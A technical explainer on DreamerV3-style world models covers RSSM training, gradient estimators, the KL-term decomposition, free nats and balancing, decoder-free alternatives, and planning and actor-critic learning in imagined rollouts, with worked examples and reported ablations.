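DreamerV3 updates its world model on batches of 16 recorded sequences, each 64 steps long. On Atari, it makes one update for every 128 steps of play.

1. The program picks chunks from the replay buffer, its store of past experience. A chunk may begin in the middle of an episode, so the GRU needs a starting state. DreamerV3 saves its latent states in the buffer during play and starts from the saved one.
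2. A convolutional network reduces each image to a small grid of features, 4 by 4 or 6 by 6. It can process all 1,024 images in parallel.
3. The RSSM then filters its way through the chunk, drawing each $z_t$ from the posterior. This part must run in sequence because $h_{t+1}$ depends on $z_t$.
4. The decoder and the two heads make their predictions for every step.
5. The program scores the predictions against the recording and adds the KL term, which DreamerV3 weights and clips in ways that the plain bound does not.
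6. Backpropagation computes how each weight affects the total. The gradient runs from the decoder through the sample into the posterior and the encoder, and through the GRU to earlier steps, as far back as the start of the chunk. DreamerV3 clips the gradient of any weight matrix if it exceeds 30 per cent of the size of the matrix, and then adjusts the weights.

PlaNet estimates the bound's averages over the posterior from a single sample. In this calculation, each $h_t$ is computed from posterior samples already conditioned on the recorded images, so the standard bound trains the prior only on one-step predictions.

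### Gradients through a random draw

Step 6 needs a derivative of the sample with respect to the network's outputs. For Gaussian variables, PlaNet and the first Dreamer agent use reparameterisation. Instead of drawing $z$ directly, the program draws noise $\varepsilon$ from a standard Gaussian and computes

$$z=\mu+\sigma\,\varepsilon,\qquad \frac{\partial z}{\partial\mu}=1,\qquad \frac{\partial z}{\partial\sigma}=\varepsilon$$

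The randomness now comes from an input that does not depend on the weights, and the rest is ordinary arithmetic. For example, if $\mu=0.4$, $\sigma=0.2$ and $\varepsilon=-1.5$, then $z=\mu+\sigma\varepsilon=0.1$. If the loss has a slope of $-2$ in $z$, increasing $z$ slightly would lower the loss. The gradient is $-2$ for $\mu$ and $+3$ for $\sigma$, so the update raises the mean and shrinks the spread. Both changes would have increased $z$ for this draw.

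A categorical sample can't be written as a differentiable function of its probabilities and independent noise, so DreamerV2 and DreamerV3 use the biased straight-through estimator. A single coin variable shows where the bias comes from. Suppose the decoder outputs brightness 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and the recorded screen shows heads. The loss is $\tfrac12(1-z)^2$, where $z$ is the heads entry of the code. If the posterior gives heads probability $p$, the average loss is $\tfrac12(1-p)$, which has slope $-0.5$ in $p$. The straight-through estimator instead uses the slope of the loss at the sampled code, which is 0 after heads and $-1$ after tails, or $-(1-p)$ on average. The two slopes agree at $p=0.5$, but at $p=0.9$ the average estimate is $-0.1$, a fifth of the true slope. The estimate has the right sign on average, so training still moves towards heads, but more and more slowly as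 $p$ approaches 1. The estimator would be exact if the loss were linear in the code.

### Symlog and twohot losses

A Gaussian likelihood amounts to a squared error, which behaves badly when quantities differ greatly in size. DreamerV3 uses one configuration for every task, so its losses must cope with rewards and sensor readings of any magnitude. For vector inputs, such as joint angles or the contents of a Minecraft inventory, Hafner and colleagues train the decoder to predict a compressed value:

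$$\mathrm{symlog}(x)=\mathrm{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x|+1)$$

The symlog function is close to $x$ near zero and logarithmic for large values. If the target is 1,000 and the network outputs 0, the ordinary loss $\tfrac12(\hat x-x)^2$ is 500,000. If the target is symlog-transformed first, the loss is about 24.

DreamerV3 treats reward prediction as classification. The reward head outputs probabilities over a fixed set of bins, whose values range from about minus 485 million to plus 485 million and are closest together near zero. A target between two bins becomes a "twohot" vector, with weight on its two neighbours in proportion to how close they are. If neighbouring bins were at 1 and 2, a reward of 1.25 would put 0.75 on the first and 0.25 on the second. The head trains with a cross-entropy loss and predicts the probability-weighted average of the bin values. Because the loss depends only on the probabilities,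 a huge reward does not produce a huge gradient. The head can also represent a reward that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whereas a Gaussian with fixed variance can only predict the mean, 0.5.

Hafner and colleagues initialise the last layer of the reward head to zero, because a randomly initialised head can predict large rewards that delay the start of learning. When they removed their stabilising techniques one at a time, the KL objective mattered most, followed by return normalisation and then the twohot loss.

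### Small objects among 12,288 pixel errors

PlaNet's decoder outputs the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1 for every pixel value. Apart from a constant, the negative log-likelihood of an image is then

$$\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{12288}(o_{t,i}-\hat o_{t,i})^2$$

A 64 by 64 pixel colour image contributes 12,288 squared errors to the loss at each step, and the reward contributes one. A 4 by 4 pixel object contributes 48, or 0.4 per cent of the total.

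Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the object differs from the background by 0.5 in each of its 48 values. Omitting the object adds $\tfrac12\times48\times0.25=6$ nats to the loss. An error of 8 brightness levels out of 256 across the whole picture adds the same amount. Most people would hardly notice the brightness error, but omitting the object may remove the only thing that matters for the task.

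Encoding the object also adds to the KL term. A 4-by-4 object can occupy 3,721 positions in the image. If it appears at a random one, the prior cannot predict which, and recording the exact position adds $\ln 3721$, or 8.2 nats. If the object appears for only one step, the plain bound is higher when the model ignores it, because 8.2 nats is more than the 6 nats gained in reconstruction. An object that stays in view and moves predictably is worth encoding, because $h_t$ can carry its position while the model gains the 6 nats at every step. DreamerV3 reduces the pressure on the encoder by multiplying its share of the KL term by 0.1, partly because single pixels can matter in games.

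When the background never changes, a small object's share of the pixels understates its share of the reconstruction error. The decoder can store the background in its own weights, so the error from those pixels falls almost to zero even if the latent state carries no information about them, and the small object accounts for much of what remains. This probably explains why DreamerV3 scores 20 out of a possible 21 in Pong, although the ball covers only a few pixels. A moving background causes new errors at every step, and only the latent state can reduce them.

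*StarWM* (2026) tests this directly with images of simple shapes, using small classifiers, called probes, to read a shape's relevant attributes from DreamerV3's latent state. With a shape in a fixed position on a plain background, every probe was 100 per cent accurate at horizons of up to 15 steps. Accuracy fell as the images included more irrelevant content. DreamerV3 still encoded the shape's position precisely, although position had no bearing on the objective. The model had enough capacity in the plain case, so the drop in accuracy probably comes from how reconstruction uses that capacity.

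### Which signals shape the state

The first Dreamer paper compares three ways to train the latent state on 20 control tasks. One version reconstructs images and rewards. Another predicts rewards only. The third replaces the decoder with a contrastive loss, which asks whether a state can be matched to its own image among the other images in the batch:

$$\ln q(s_t\mid o_t)-\ln\sum_{o'}q(s_t\mid o')$$

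This is large when the state fits its own image much better than the rest. But it stops improving once the model can tell the images apart. Dreamer's batches contain 2,500 images, so the loss can measure at most $\ln 2500$, or about 7.8 nats per step, and a state could reach that limit without encoding everything needed for control.

Reconstruction gave the best results on most tasks. The contrastive version solved about half of the tasks, and reward prediction alone was not sufficient. Hafner and colleagues leave open whether reward prediction would succeed with more data. In principle, a large and varied set of recordings should be enough, but a reward is a single number that is zero for long stretches in many tasks, so it gives the model little to learn from.

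DreamerV3 repeats the comparison on 14 varied tasks by blocking gradients to the latent state, either those from reward and value prediction or those from reconstruction. Blocking the reconstruction gradients hurt average performance much more, though the effect varied between tasks. Hafner and colleagues conclude that the agent relies mainly on its unsupervised objective, unlike most earlier algorithms.

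This ablation does not show that the model has to reconstruct pixels, because it removes a dense training signal without replacing it. Rewards alone provide little information about most of what the agent sees, and the KL term discourages the state from encoding the rest, since a state that never changes is perfectly predictable. The reconstruction-free agents are a more interesting test because they replace reconstruction with another dense signal.

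### Replacing the decoder

*MuDreamer* (Burchi and Timofte, 2024) keeps DreamerV3's RSSM and also trains it to predict the value, which estimates the rewards still to come, and the action the agent took between the previous state and the current image. Predicting the action requires the encoder to pick out whatever the action changed. These two predictions alone do not prevent collapse on every task, so *MuDreamer* adds batch normalisation, which rescales each feature using its mean and spread across the batch.

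On the same 20 control tasks, with 1 million steps each, MuDreamer averages 784.7 points and DreamerV3 739.6. The difference is not clear-cut, because MuDreamer scores higher on ten tasks and lower on nine, and most of its lead comes from a few large gains, such as 860 against 353 on a walking four-legged robot. Burchi and Timofte used three runs per task and took DreamerV3's scores from its paper.

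Their ablations are more informative, because they change one part at a time:

| Version of MuDreamer | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 784.7 |
| Without batch normalisation | 689.5 |
| Without action prediction | 648.0 |
| Without value prediction | 628.8 |
| Without action or value prediction | 505.4 |

The last version learns only from rewards, continuation flags and the KL term. It loses more than a third of the score but still does far better than "not sufficient" would suggest, perhaps because many of these tasks give a reward at almost every step.

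*R2-Dreamer* compares the state with the encoder's features instead of with pixels. A linear layer maps the state to a vector $k_t$ of the same size as the image's feature vector $e_t$. Over all the steps in a batch, the program computes the correlation $C_{ij}$ between feature $i$ of one and feature $j$ of the other, and minimises

$$\sum_i(1-C_{ii})^2+\alpha\sum_{i\ne j}C_{ij}^2$$

The first sum is small when each feature of $k_t$ correlates strongly with the matching feature of $e_t$. The second discourages different features from duplicating each other. A state that never changes correlates with nothing, so it incurs the full penalty in the first sum. This penalty removes the need for image augmentation. DreamerPro, an earlier decoder-free agent, depends on augmenting images with random shifts. In the R2-Dreamer experiments, removing those shifts reduced DreamerPro's performance nearly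 to that of a Dreamer with no visual objective.

R2-Dreamer roughly matches DreamerV3 on 20 control tasks and on 50 robot-arm tasks. It is also faster, taking 4.4 hours per million steps, compared with 7.0 for a DreamerV3 in the same code base and 6.6 for the official version. It beats every baseline by a wide margin on five tasks with shrunken objects, where a ball is a twelfth of its normal size, a pole a twentieth of its normal width and a target a third of its normal size. Adding random shifts worsens R2-Dreamer's results on these tasks. The results fit the pixel arithmetic, although the R2-Dreamer team designed the benchmark itself.

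A state can match the current image and still contain little that helps to predict the next one. Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger*, therefore shift the target one step ahead. Their agent, NE-Dreamer, uses a small transformer to predict the features of the next image from the history of states and actions. On four navigation tasks in three-dimensional rooms that require the agent to remember what it has seen, NE-Dreamer scored well above DreamerV3, R2-Dreamer and DreamerPro. Removing either the transformer or the one-step shift eliminated most of the gain.

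The size of that lead may not carry over to larger models. All the world models in the comparison had 12 million parameters, while Hafner and colleagues used 200 million for the same family of environments. None of the ablations keeps the decoder and adds the transformer, so we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from dropping reconstruction and how much from adding a second sequence model. On the standard control tasks, NE-Dreamer only matches the others. Bredis and colleagues describe those tasks as close to saturated, so matching the others there is weak evidence that any of these agents can do without a decoder on other tasks.

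Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional Minecraft, is a harder test, with many different objects and rare rewards. Hauri and Zenke (2026), in *Dreamer-CDP*, also predict the features of the next image, using a small network that reads only $h_{t+1}$. They compare a set of agents by Crafter score, which gives extra weight to rare achievements:

| Agent | Crafter score |
|---|---|
| Dreamer-CDP | 16.2% |
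| DreamerV3 | 14.5% |
| Dreamer-CDP, reward gradients blocked | 12.7% |
| MuDreamer | 7.3% |
| Dreamer-CDP without the KL losses | 6.3% |
| DreamerPro | 4.7% |
| DreamerV3 without reconstruction | 3.2% |

The drop from 14.5 to 3.2 per cent confirms that DreamerV3 depends on reconstruction, and the top row shows that predicted features can replace it. Dreamer-CDP's lead over DreamerV3 is not statistically significant (p = 0.10), and its total reward is lower, at 9.8 against 11.7. MuDreamer does well on robot control but badly on Crafter, which Hauri and Zenke attribute to Crafter's weak action signal. Pushing a joint visibly moves a robot, but many actions in Crafter change little on the screen.

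### Moving backgrounds

The largest differences appear when the background moves. Burchi and Timofte replaced the plain backgrounds of the 20 control tasks with real videos of driving cars, using different videos for training and testing. MuDreamer averages 517.0 points, DreamerPro 445.2 and DreamerV3 83.6, which is little better than the 47.9 of an agent that acts at random. In the task of catching a small ball in a cup, the video backgrounds reduce DreamerV3's score from 957 to 28 and MuDreamer's only from 931 to 905.

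To see what the states contained, Burchi and Timofte trained a separate decoder for MuDreamer that could not influence the rest of the model. This decoder reconstructs the robot's body in front of a blurred or single-coloured background, while DreamerV3's decoder reconstructs the background but not the body. The cars in the background move independently of the robot's actions, so their movements do not help predict those actions.

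Predicting actions and values does not work in every case. On the harder version of a task in which an arm must reach a small target, MuDreamer scores 733 with a plain background but 13.5 with video backgrounds. On a task that requires keeping a one-legged robot upright, its score falls from 884 to 5.4, while DreamerPro scores 296.5 with video backgrounds. R2-Dreamer's developers expect their agent to cope with moving backgrounds but have not tested it on them.

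Removing the decoder may not be necessary either. The agent in *TaskSense* (2026) still reconstructs images, but an attention mechanism first filters out what appears irrelevant to the task. It matches DreamerV3 on nearly all the standard control tasks and beats it on every task tested with natural video backgrounds. This suggests that the harm comes from reconstructing everything rather than from reconstruction itself. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) replaces Dreamer's reconstruction loss with one based on bisimulation. Under this criterion, two situations count as the same if they lead to the same rewards and the same kinds of next situation, however different they look.

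### Learning before the task is known

Filtering by relevance works only if the model knows the task while it learns. Reconstruction doesn't need to know the task, which should make it more useful when the reward comes later. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher et al., 2026) tests this case. Its agents explore without a task, driven by 24 different internal rewards, such as a bonus for reaching states the model predicts badly. Task rewards never shape the world model. Afterwards, an actor learns each task inside the model, without further practice in the real environment.

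Keller and colleagues combine these exploration methods with the training objectives of DreamerV3, which reconstructs observations, and of NE-Dreamer and R2-Dreamer, which have no decoder. Reconstruction generally performs best, both on control tasks with body measurements as input and on Craftax, a fast version of Crafter played from images. The best agent in Craftax reaches 51 per cent of the score of an agent that trained on the task from the start. But exploration methods that reward an agent for having distinguishable effects on its surroundings work better in Craftax with the two decoder-free objectives. When a model trained on a standing robot has to support walking and running, R2-Dreamer can do well from body measurements, while reconstruction works well with camera images. The three objectives also use different auxiliary networks and loss weights, so Keller and colleagues present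 this as a comparison of whole training strategies, not of isolated losses.

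## The KL term: what it measures and how it is balanced

Only the KL term trains an RSSM's prior, whether or not the model has a decoder. A large KL value may mean that the prior is wrong, or only that the image contained something no model could have predicted. PlaNet and its successors handle the term in different ways, largely because it both trains the prior and limits how much information the posterior takes from the image.

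### Information and mismatch

Take one value of $h$ and all the observations that could follow it. Averaging the posterior over these observations gives the aggregate posterior:

$$\bar q(z\mid h)=\mathbb E_{o\mid h}\big[q(z\mid h,o)\big]$$

This is the best prediction of $z$ that any prior could make from $h$ alone. Now write the logarithm inside the KL divergence as $\ln(q/p)=\ln(q/\bar q)+\ln(\bar q/p)$ and average over $o$ and $z$. The expected KL splits into two parts:

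$$\mathbb E_{o\mid h}\,\mathrm{KL}[q(z\mid h,o)\,\|\,p(z\mid h)]=\underbrace{I(z;o\mid h)}_{\text{information}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}[\bar q(z\mid h)\,\|\,p(z\mid h)]}_{\text{mismatch}}$$

The information part is the mutual information between $z$ and the new observation, given $h$. It is zero if the posterior ignores the observation. It does not contain the prior $p$, so improving the prior cannot reduce it. Only the mismatch is an error in the prior, and it is zero if the prior equals the aggregate posterior.

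Here are four ways to model the corridor's coin. The posterior is symmetrical, so a posterior of 0.9 assigns probability 0.9 to whichever face the screen shows.

| Posterior on the face shown | Prior on heads | Information | Mismatch | Expected KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.693 | 0.511 | 1.204 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.368 | 0.337 | 0.705 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

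The top row is a perfect model, and all of its KL, $\ln 2$ per flip, is information about the screen. In the third row, the posterior gets one flip in ten wrong and the prior strongly favours heads, yet the total KL is almost the same. The bottom row has the lowest KL but the least useful model, because $z$ is independent of the screen. A KL curve that falls during training can therefore mean either that the prior is improving or that the posterior is recording less information.

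In the earlier comparison of Gaussian and categorical variables, the best single Gaussian prior for the coin had an average KL of 2.31 nats. Under this split, about 0.7 nats of that is information, and the other 1.6 is mismatch that training cannot remove while the prior has one peak and the posteriors stay that precise.

The information part of the KL term can also reflect model error, because both it and the mismatch depend on what $h$ contains. Suppose the GRU fails to keep an accurate count of the robot's steps. Each new image then adds information about the position, which raises the information part, even though the prior may be perfectly calibrated given its poor input. Training can correct this memory error, since the gradient of the KL term reaches the GRU through $h$, but only for facts that later images show again.

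### Posterior collapse and unpredictable detail

Training can lower the KL term by making the posterior encode less about the image. In the extreme case, called posterior collapse, the posterior equals the prior whatever the image shows. Images enter the state only through $z$, so the state then contains no information about them.

Collapse can also affect single features. In the earlier example of a 4-by-4 pixel object that appears for only one step, the plain bound favours leaving the object out, even if it determines the outcome of the game.

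The danger is greatest early in training. An untrained model that assigns equal probability to the corridor's 100 positions has a KL of $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats, at every step, while a trained one would have almost none. The KL would fall if the GRU learned to count steps, or if the posterior stopped recording the position. If the posterior changes first, there is nothing left in $z$ for the prior to learn from. Hafner and colleagues changed the term in DreamerV2 for this reason, arguing that learning the dynamics is hard and that a poorly trained prior should not shape the representation. Holeček and Lisý found that DreamerV3's objective can still cause collapse in random environments, which suggests that the later remedies have not removed the problem.

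If the KL term has too little weight, the posterior records details that the prior cannot predict. With 32 variables of 64 classes each, $z_t$ can hold up to 133 nats about each image, enough for a good deal of flicker and camera noise. Even a perfect prior can only spread its probability over the possible noise values, so each imagined step feeds a random sample of that noise into the sequence model.

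Redundant detail causes a subtler problem. DreamerV3's prior is factorised, so it predicts the 32 variables independently given $h$. Suppose two variables both record the coin. In the aggregate posterior they always agree, but a factorised prior with the right odds for each makes them disagree half the time. The expected KL is $2\ln 2$, of which $\ln 2$ is information and $\ln 2$ is mismatch. Training this prior cannot remove the mismatch, but the posterior can remove it by recording the coin only once, which is why DreamerV3 keeps some pressure on the posterior to match the prior. Hafner and colleagues write that making the representations more predictable allows them to use a factorised prior, which is fast to sample. The argument that a categorical prior can exactly fit any mixture of posteriors therefore holds for one variable, but not for 32 predicted independently.

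Evidence from a related kind of agent supports some regularisation. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) studies agents that train on many related tasks to adapt quickly to new ones. Their recurrent encoder learns by prediction, with a KL penalty on its latent variables. Without the penalty, the latent states matched the ideal summary of the evidence less closely on most tasks. The exception was a bandit task with changing odds, where the match improved slightly.

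### Free nats

PlaNet gives the KL term the same weight as the reconstruction loss but allows the model 3 "free nats". The loss stops falling once the divergence is below 3 nats, so the model can record up to 3 nats of information about each image without penalty. Kingma and colleagues introduced this technique in 2016 as "free bits". An earlier version of PlaNet also pulled the latent state towards a fixed global distribution, but Hafner and colleagues dropped this as unnecessary. The PlaNet paper still lists the scale of the KL term among its three most important hyperparameters, along with the learning rate and the number of times the agent repeats each action.

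DreamerV3 lowers the threshold to 1 nat and uses it in two separate losses. For each, the program computes

$$\max\big(1,\ \mathrm{KL}[\,q(z_t\mid h_t,o_t)\,\|\,p(z_t\mid h_t)\,]\big)$$

DreamerV3 clips the KL divergence for the whole of $z_t$, summed over all its variables, at each step of each sequence. Clipping each variable separately would leave up to 32 nats unpenalized at every step. Clipping an average over many steps would also behave differently. Suppose $z_t$ encodes a coin flip, the prior gives heads a probability of 0.83, and the posterior is certain of the outcome. The KL is 0.19 nats for heads and 1.77 for tails, which averages 0.98 if both come up equally often. Clipping that average at 1 would leave the prior unchanged. With DreamerV3's step-by-step clipping, heads has no effect, but each tails raises the prior's probability of tails until it is at least 0.37.

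Because of the maximum, the loss is constant and has no gradient below the threshold, while just above it the gradient has its full size. Hafner and colleagues introduced this clipping to avoid a degenerate solution in which the dynamics are trivial to predict because $z$ contains no information about the input. When the divergence is below the threshold, the world model trains only on its predictions of images, rewards and continuation.

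### KL balancing and DreamerV3's two losses

Free nats do not change the relative speed at which the prior and the posterior move towards each other. DreamerV2 does this with KL balancing:

$$\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}[\,\mathrm{sg}(q)\,\|\,p\,]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}[\,q\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(p)\,],\qquad \alpha=0.8$$

The stop-gradient operator $\mathrm{sg}$ returns its input unchanged but blocks gradients. The expression therefore equals the ordinary KL divergence, but its gradient is weighted 0.8 for the prior and 0.2 for the posterior. PlaNet already used a version of this idea in an optional objective for training multi-step predictions, which kept gradients from the longer predictions from reaching the posterior.

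In KL balancing, the posterior's share of the gradient contains the cross-entropy as well as the entropy, so it shifts the posterior towards outcomes the prior already favours and makes the posterior less certain. Burchi and Timofte describe KL balancing as separate scaling of the prior's cross-entropy and the posterior's entropy, which captures the intention but omits the cross-entropy in the posterior's gradient.

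Suppose the posterior gives a binary variable a probability of 0.9 and the prior gives it 0.5. The gradient of the KL with respect to the log-odds has magnitude 0.40 for the prior and 0.20 for the posterior, so a plain gradient step moves the prior about twice as far as the posterior. With DreamerV2's weights the prior moves about eight times as far, and with DreamerV3's about twenty times, provided that the KL summed over all variables exceeds 1 nat.

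DreamerV3 uses the two halves as separate losses. The dynamics loss, with weight 1, trains the prior towards a fixed posterior. The representation loss, with weight 0.1, trains the posterior towards a fixed prior. In the first version of the DreamerV3 paper, from January 2023, the dynamics loss had a weight of 0.5. The table gives the weights relative to a reconstruction loss of weight 1.

| Agent | Weight for the prior | Weight for the posterior | Free nats |
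|---|---|---|---|
| PlaNet | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| DreamerV2, Atari | 0.08 | 0.02 | None in its loss equation |
| DreamerV2, robot control | 0.8 | 0.2 | None in its loss equation |
| DreamerV3, first version | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |
| DreamerV3, current version | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |

The weight on the posterior's KL loss determines how much detail is worth recording. At a weight of 0.1, recording the position of the 4-by-4 object adds 0.8 nats to the loss instead of 8.2 and still lowers the other terms by 6, so it now reduces the total loss. The weight on the prior's KL loss, the dynamics loss, does not affect what is worth recording at the current step, because the stop-gradient blocks its gradient to the current posterior. But the prior at step $t$ depends on $h_t$, which depends on $z_{t-1}$, so the dynamics loss still trains earlier posteriors through the GRU to record whatever helps predict the next state.

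DreamerV2 needed a KL scale of 0.1 for Atari and 1 for robot control. Hafner and colleagues explain that complex three-dimensional scenes contain much irrelevant detail and need strong regularisation, whereas games with static backgrounds need weak regularisation. They found that combining free nats with a small representation loss allowed one setting for both. This plausibly works because the regulariser switches off when the KL falls below 1 nat, which happens often in simple games, where little changes between frames, but not in complex scenes.

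### The uniform mixture

DreamerV3 mixes 1 per cent of a uniform distribution into both the prior and the posterior to limit spikes in the KL losses. These spikes occur when the prior puts almost all its probability on one class and the posterior on another. If the prior gives the posterior's class a probability of $10^{-20}$, that variable contributes 46 nats. With the mixture and 64 classes, no class can have a probability below about 0.00016, and the largest possible KL for one variable is 8.7 nats.

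Even when both networks put all their probability on the same class for each variable, the mixture makes at least one of the 32 variables take a different class on about 27 per cent of steps. The decoder and the sequence model are exposed to this noise throughout training, so they can learn to tolerate it.

### What the ablations found

In DreamerV2's test on 55 Atari games, KL balancing scored higher than the standard KL term on 44 games and lower on 6. On the other 5, the scores were within 5 per cent of each other. Removing balancing lowered the average capped score from 0.25 to 0.16, a larger drop than switching to Gaussian variables caused. The median score across games was 164 per cent of a professional gamer's with balancing and 84 per cent without it.

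The experiment does not isolate the effect of the ratio between the two weights. Switching balancing off made the weights equal, but if the overall scale stayed at 0.1, it also raised the posterior's weight from 0.02 to 0.1. Some of the gain from balancing may therefore have come from weaker regularisation of the posterior. Testing an agent with the standard KL term and a smaller scale would have separated the two effects.

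In DreamerV3, the KL objective mattered more than any other robustness technique. However, Hafner and colleagues count KL balancing and free nats as one technique, so their ranking does not show how much each contributes. They also report that each robustness technique is critical on some tasks and may have no effect on others.

Later work has tested whether the KL term is needed more than how to set it. For example, Hauri and Zenke's decoder-free agent did far worse on Crafter without the KL losses. This confirms that such an agent needs the term, but does not show whether a threshold of 1 nat is better than 3, or a ratio of 10 to 1 better than 4 to 1. Dreamer 4 does not use these settings, because Hafner and colleagues trained its world model with a new objective and architecture.

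### What the threshold leaves uncorrected

When the KL at a step is below 1 nat, the prior receives no gradient from that step, because the reconstruction, reward and continuation losses do not train it. The threshold applies to the sum of information and mismatch, so it cannot leave the information unpenalized while still correcting the mismatch.

Suppose $z$ records both the robot's position and the coin. The prior correctly gives the coin even odds, but it puts only 0.75 on the correct position. Ignoring the uniform mixture, the KL is $0.693+0.288=0.981$. This is below the one free nat, so the KL loss stops correcting the prior, and in a rollout the model draws a wrong position about one time in four. If the screen were switched off, the KL would have no information part, and the whole free nat could be mismatch. The prior could then put as little as 0.37 on the correct position without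 being corrected. With PlaNet's 3 free nats, it could put as little as 0.05 there.

These are worst cases. The threshold applies to the summed KL, so the position also trains once the other variables push the sum above 1. Steps with a higher KL also update the same weights, and the prior may generalise from them. The problem should therefore be largest in simple, predictable environments, where the KL is low almost everywhere, and small in visually busy ones.

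The KL term also gives no extra weight to important facts. An obstacle is either ahead or not, so a prior that gives it even odds adds at most 0.69 nats to the KL, the same as one irrelevant coin flip. Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, found this kind of problem in a driving simulator. They trained an RSSM with the two separate KL losses on 96,000 frames of expert driving, along with a small classifier that detects obstacles from the latent state. They applied the classifier to 100 sequences with obstacles and 100 without.

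On posterior states, the classifier ranked a random obstacle sequence above a random clear one 85 per cent of the time. After one imagined step, this fell to 79 per cent, and the average gap between the two groups' scores shrank from 4.89 to 3.59. This was the sharpest drop of the rollout, and it occurred at the one-step prediction, which the dynamics loss trains directly. Disagreement among an ensemble of five transition networks, intended as a measure of uncertainty, distinguished the two groups no better than chance.

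Kwon and colleagues conclude that the transition model loses information about the obstacle, though they present the result as a case study of one trained model. They acknowledge that the classifier was trained on posterior states and may work less well on prior states, but argue that this mismatch would cause one fixed drop at the first step, whereas accuracy kept falling afterwards. However, a mismatch would produce a sharp drop at the first step, so their data cannot show how much of that drop comes from lost information. A classifier trained on imagined states would settle the question, and they name it as the next test.

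## Learning behaviour inside imagined rollouts

An RSSM with a trained prior can predict the results of a sequence of actions, but it doesn't choose the actions. PlaNet chooses them by searching at every step. The Dreamer agents instead train an actor and a critic on imagined rollouts beforehand, so choosing an action during play takes one pass through a small network.

### Planning with the cross-entropy method

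PlaNet chooses each action with the cross-entropy method, a search algorithm that starts with a broad distribution over action sequences and narrows it around the sequences that score best.

1. The planner assigns a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 to each of the next 12 actions.
2. It draws 1,000 candidate sequences from these Gaussians.
3. For each candidate, the RSSM generates one imagined rollout from the current state, and the planner adds up the rewards that the reward head predicts along it.
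4. The planner keeps the 100 candidates with the highest totals and refits the Gaussians to them.
5. After ten rounds of steps 2 to 4, the agent executes the mean of the first Gaussian and discards the other eleven.

The agent then receives a new image, updates its state and searches again from mean 0 and variance 1. Hafner and colleagues restart the search each time to avoid local optima.

Suppose that only one action matters and its best value is 1. Of 1,000 draws from the starting Gaussian, the 100 closest to 1 lie between about 0.8 and 1.2, so the Gaussian fitted to them after one round has a mean of 0.99 and a standard deviation of about 0.1. Real plans take more rounds because the planner scores only whole sequences, and a candidate with a bad third action can reach the top 100 if its other actions are good. In PlaNet's tests, the ten-round search beat picking the best of 1,000 random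 sequences on all six tasks.

To measure how much the learned model lowers the planner's scores, Hafner and colleagues ran the same search with the true simulator in place of the RSSM. Over the six tasks, each with a maximum score of 1,000, PlaNet averages 816 and the search with the simulator averages 880. PlaNet scores slightly higher on the cheetah running task, 662 against 656. At a horizon of 12 steps, replacing the learned model with a perfect one closes about a third of PlaNet's average gap to the maximum score, 64 of 184 points.

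Hafner and colleagues varied the planner's settings on the cheetah task, again with the true simulator, and the scores ranged from 132 to 837. A horizon of 6 steps was too short, and the best was near 8. Much longer horizons lowered the score because they gave the planner more sequences to search. A long rollout can therefore lower a planner's score even when every prediction in it is exact.

A short horizon also has a drawback, because the planner ignores every reward beyond it. Suppose the corridor robot can stand still as well as walk. At step 50, all 1,000 candidates score zero, so the planner has no reason to prefer walking. PlaNet lessens this problem by repeating each action two to eight times in the simulator, so that 12 imagined steps cover 24 to 96 real ones. As a more general remedy, Hafner and colleagues proposed that future work learn a value function for the rewards beyond the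 horizon, which is what Dreamer's critic provides.

### Practice from recorded starting points

For each update, the first Dreamer agent filters 50 recorded sequences of 50 steps into 2,500 latent states. From each state, the actor picks an action, the RSSM draws the next state from its prior, and the two alternate for 15 steps. The actor and critic train on the resulting 37,500 imagined steps while the world model's weights stay fixed.

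Each imagined rollout begins from a state that the model inferred from real images, and the starting points cover whole episodes, so a rollout can begin ten steps from the corridor's doors without the model imagining the previous 90 steps. The actor chooses every action after the start, so the critic learns what the current actor would earn, even if an older, worse version of the actor recorded the episode.

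The actor learns to choose actions with high estimated returns. The first Dreamer agent updates its actor by backpropagating through the learned dynamics, while DreamerV3 makes actions more likely when their return exceeds the critic's estimate. DreamerV3's training objective also includes a small bonus for randomness in the actor's choices, which encourages exploration. Because returns can differ by orders of magnitude between tasks, DreamerV3 divides them by the range between their 5th and 95th percentiles. It never divides by less than 1, because magnifying tiny returns would also magnify their noise.

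### The lambda-return

The quantity that the critic estimates is the return, the sum of all future rewards with each step's delay multiplying a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$. DreamerV3 uses $\gamma=0.997$. A rollout allows several estimates of it. The program can add up the imagined rewards for $k$ steps and use the critic's value $v$ for everything after that:

$$R_t^{(k)} = r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\dots+\gamma^{k-1}r_{t+k-1}+\gamma^k v_{t+k}$$

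With a small $k$, the estimate depends mostly on the critic. With a large $k$, it depends more on the model and includes the randomness of more sampled steps. The $\lambda$-return averages the estimates for all values of $k$ that fit in the rollout. The program computes it backwards from the last imagined state $T$:

$$R_t^\lambda = r_t+\gamma c_t\big((1-\lambda)\,v_{t+1}+\lambda R_{t+1}^\lambda\big),\qquad R_T^\lambda=v_T$$

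The continuation flag $c_t$ removes everything after the end of an episode. Hafner and colleagues print $v_t$ where this formula has $v_{t+1}$. The formula here follows the usual definition, which the first Dreamer paper also uses.

DreamerV3 sets $\lambda$ to 0.95. For the first state of a 15-step rollout, the one-step estimate gets 5 per cent of the weight, each estimate from two to 14 steps gets 0.95 times the weight of the one before, and the 15-step estimate gets the remaining 49 per cent. With these weights, the $\lambda$-return uses an average of 10.7 imagined rewards before adding the critic's value estimate.

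A rollout from step 50 to step 65 of the corridor contains no reward, so its $\lambda$-return depends entirely on the critic. If the actor always picks the right door, the correct value is $0.997^{35}=0.90$ at step 65 and $0.997^{50}=0.86$ at step 50. If the critic is correct at step 65 but still outputs 0 for steps 51 to 64, the $\lambda$-return at step 50 is only 0.42.

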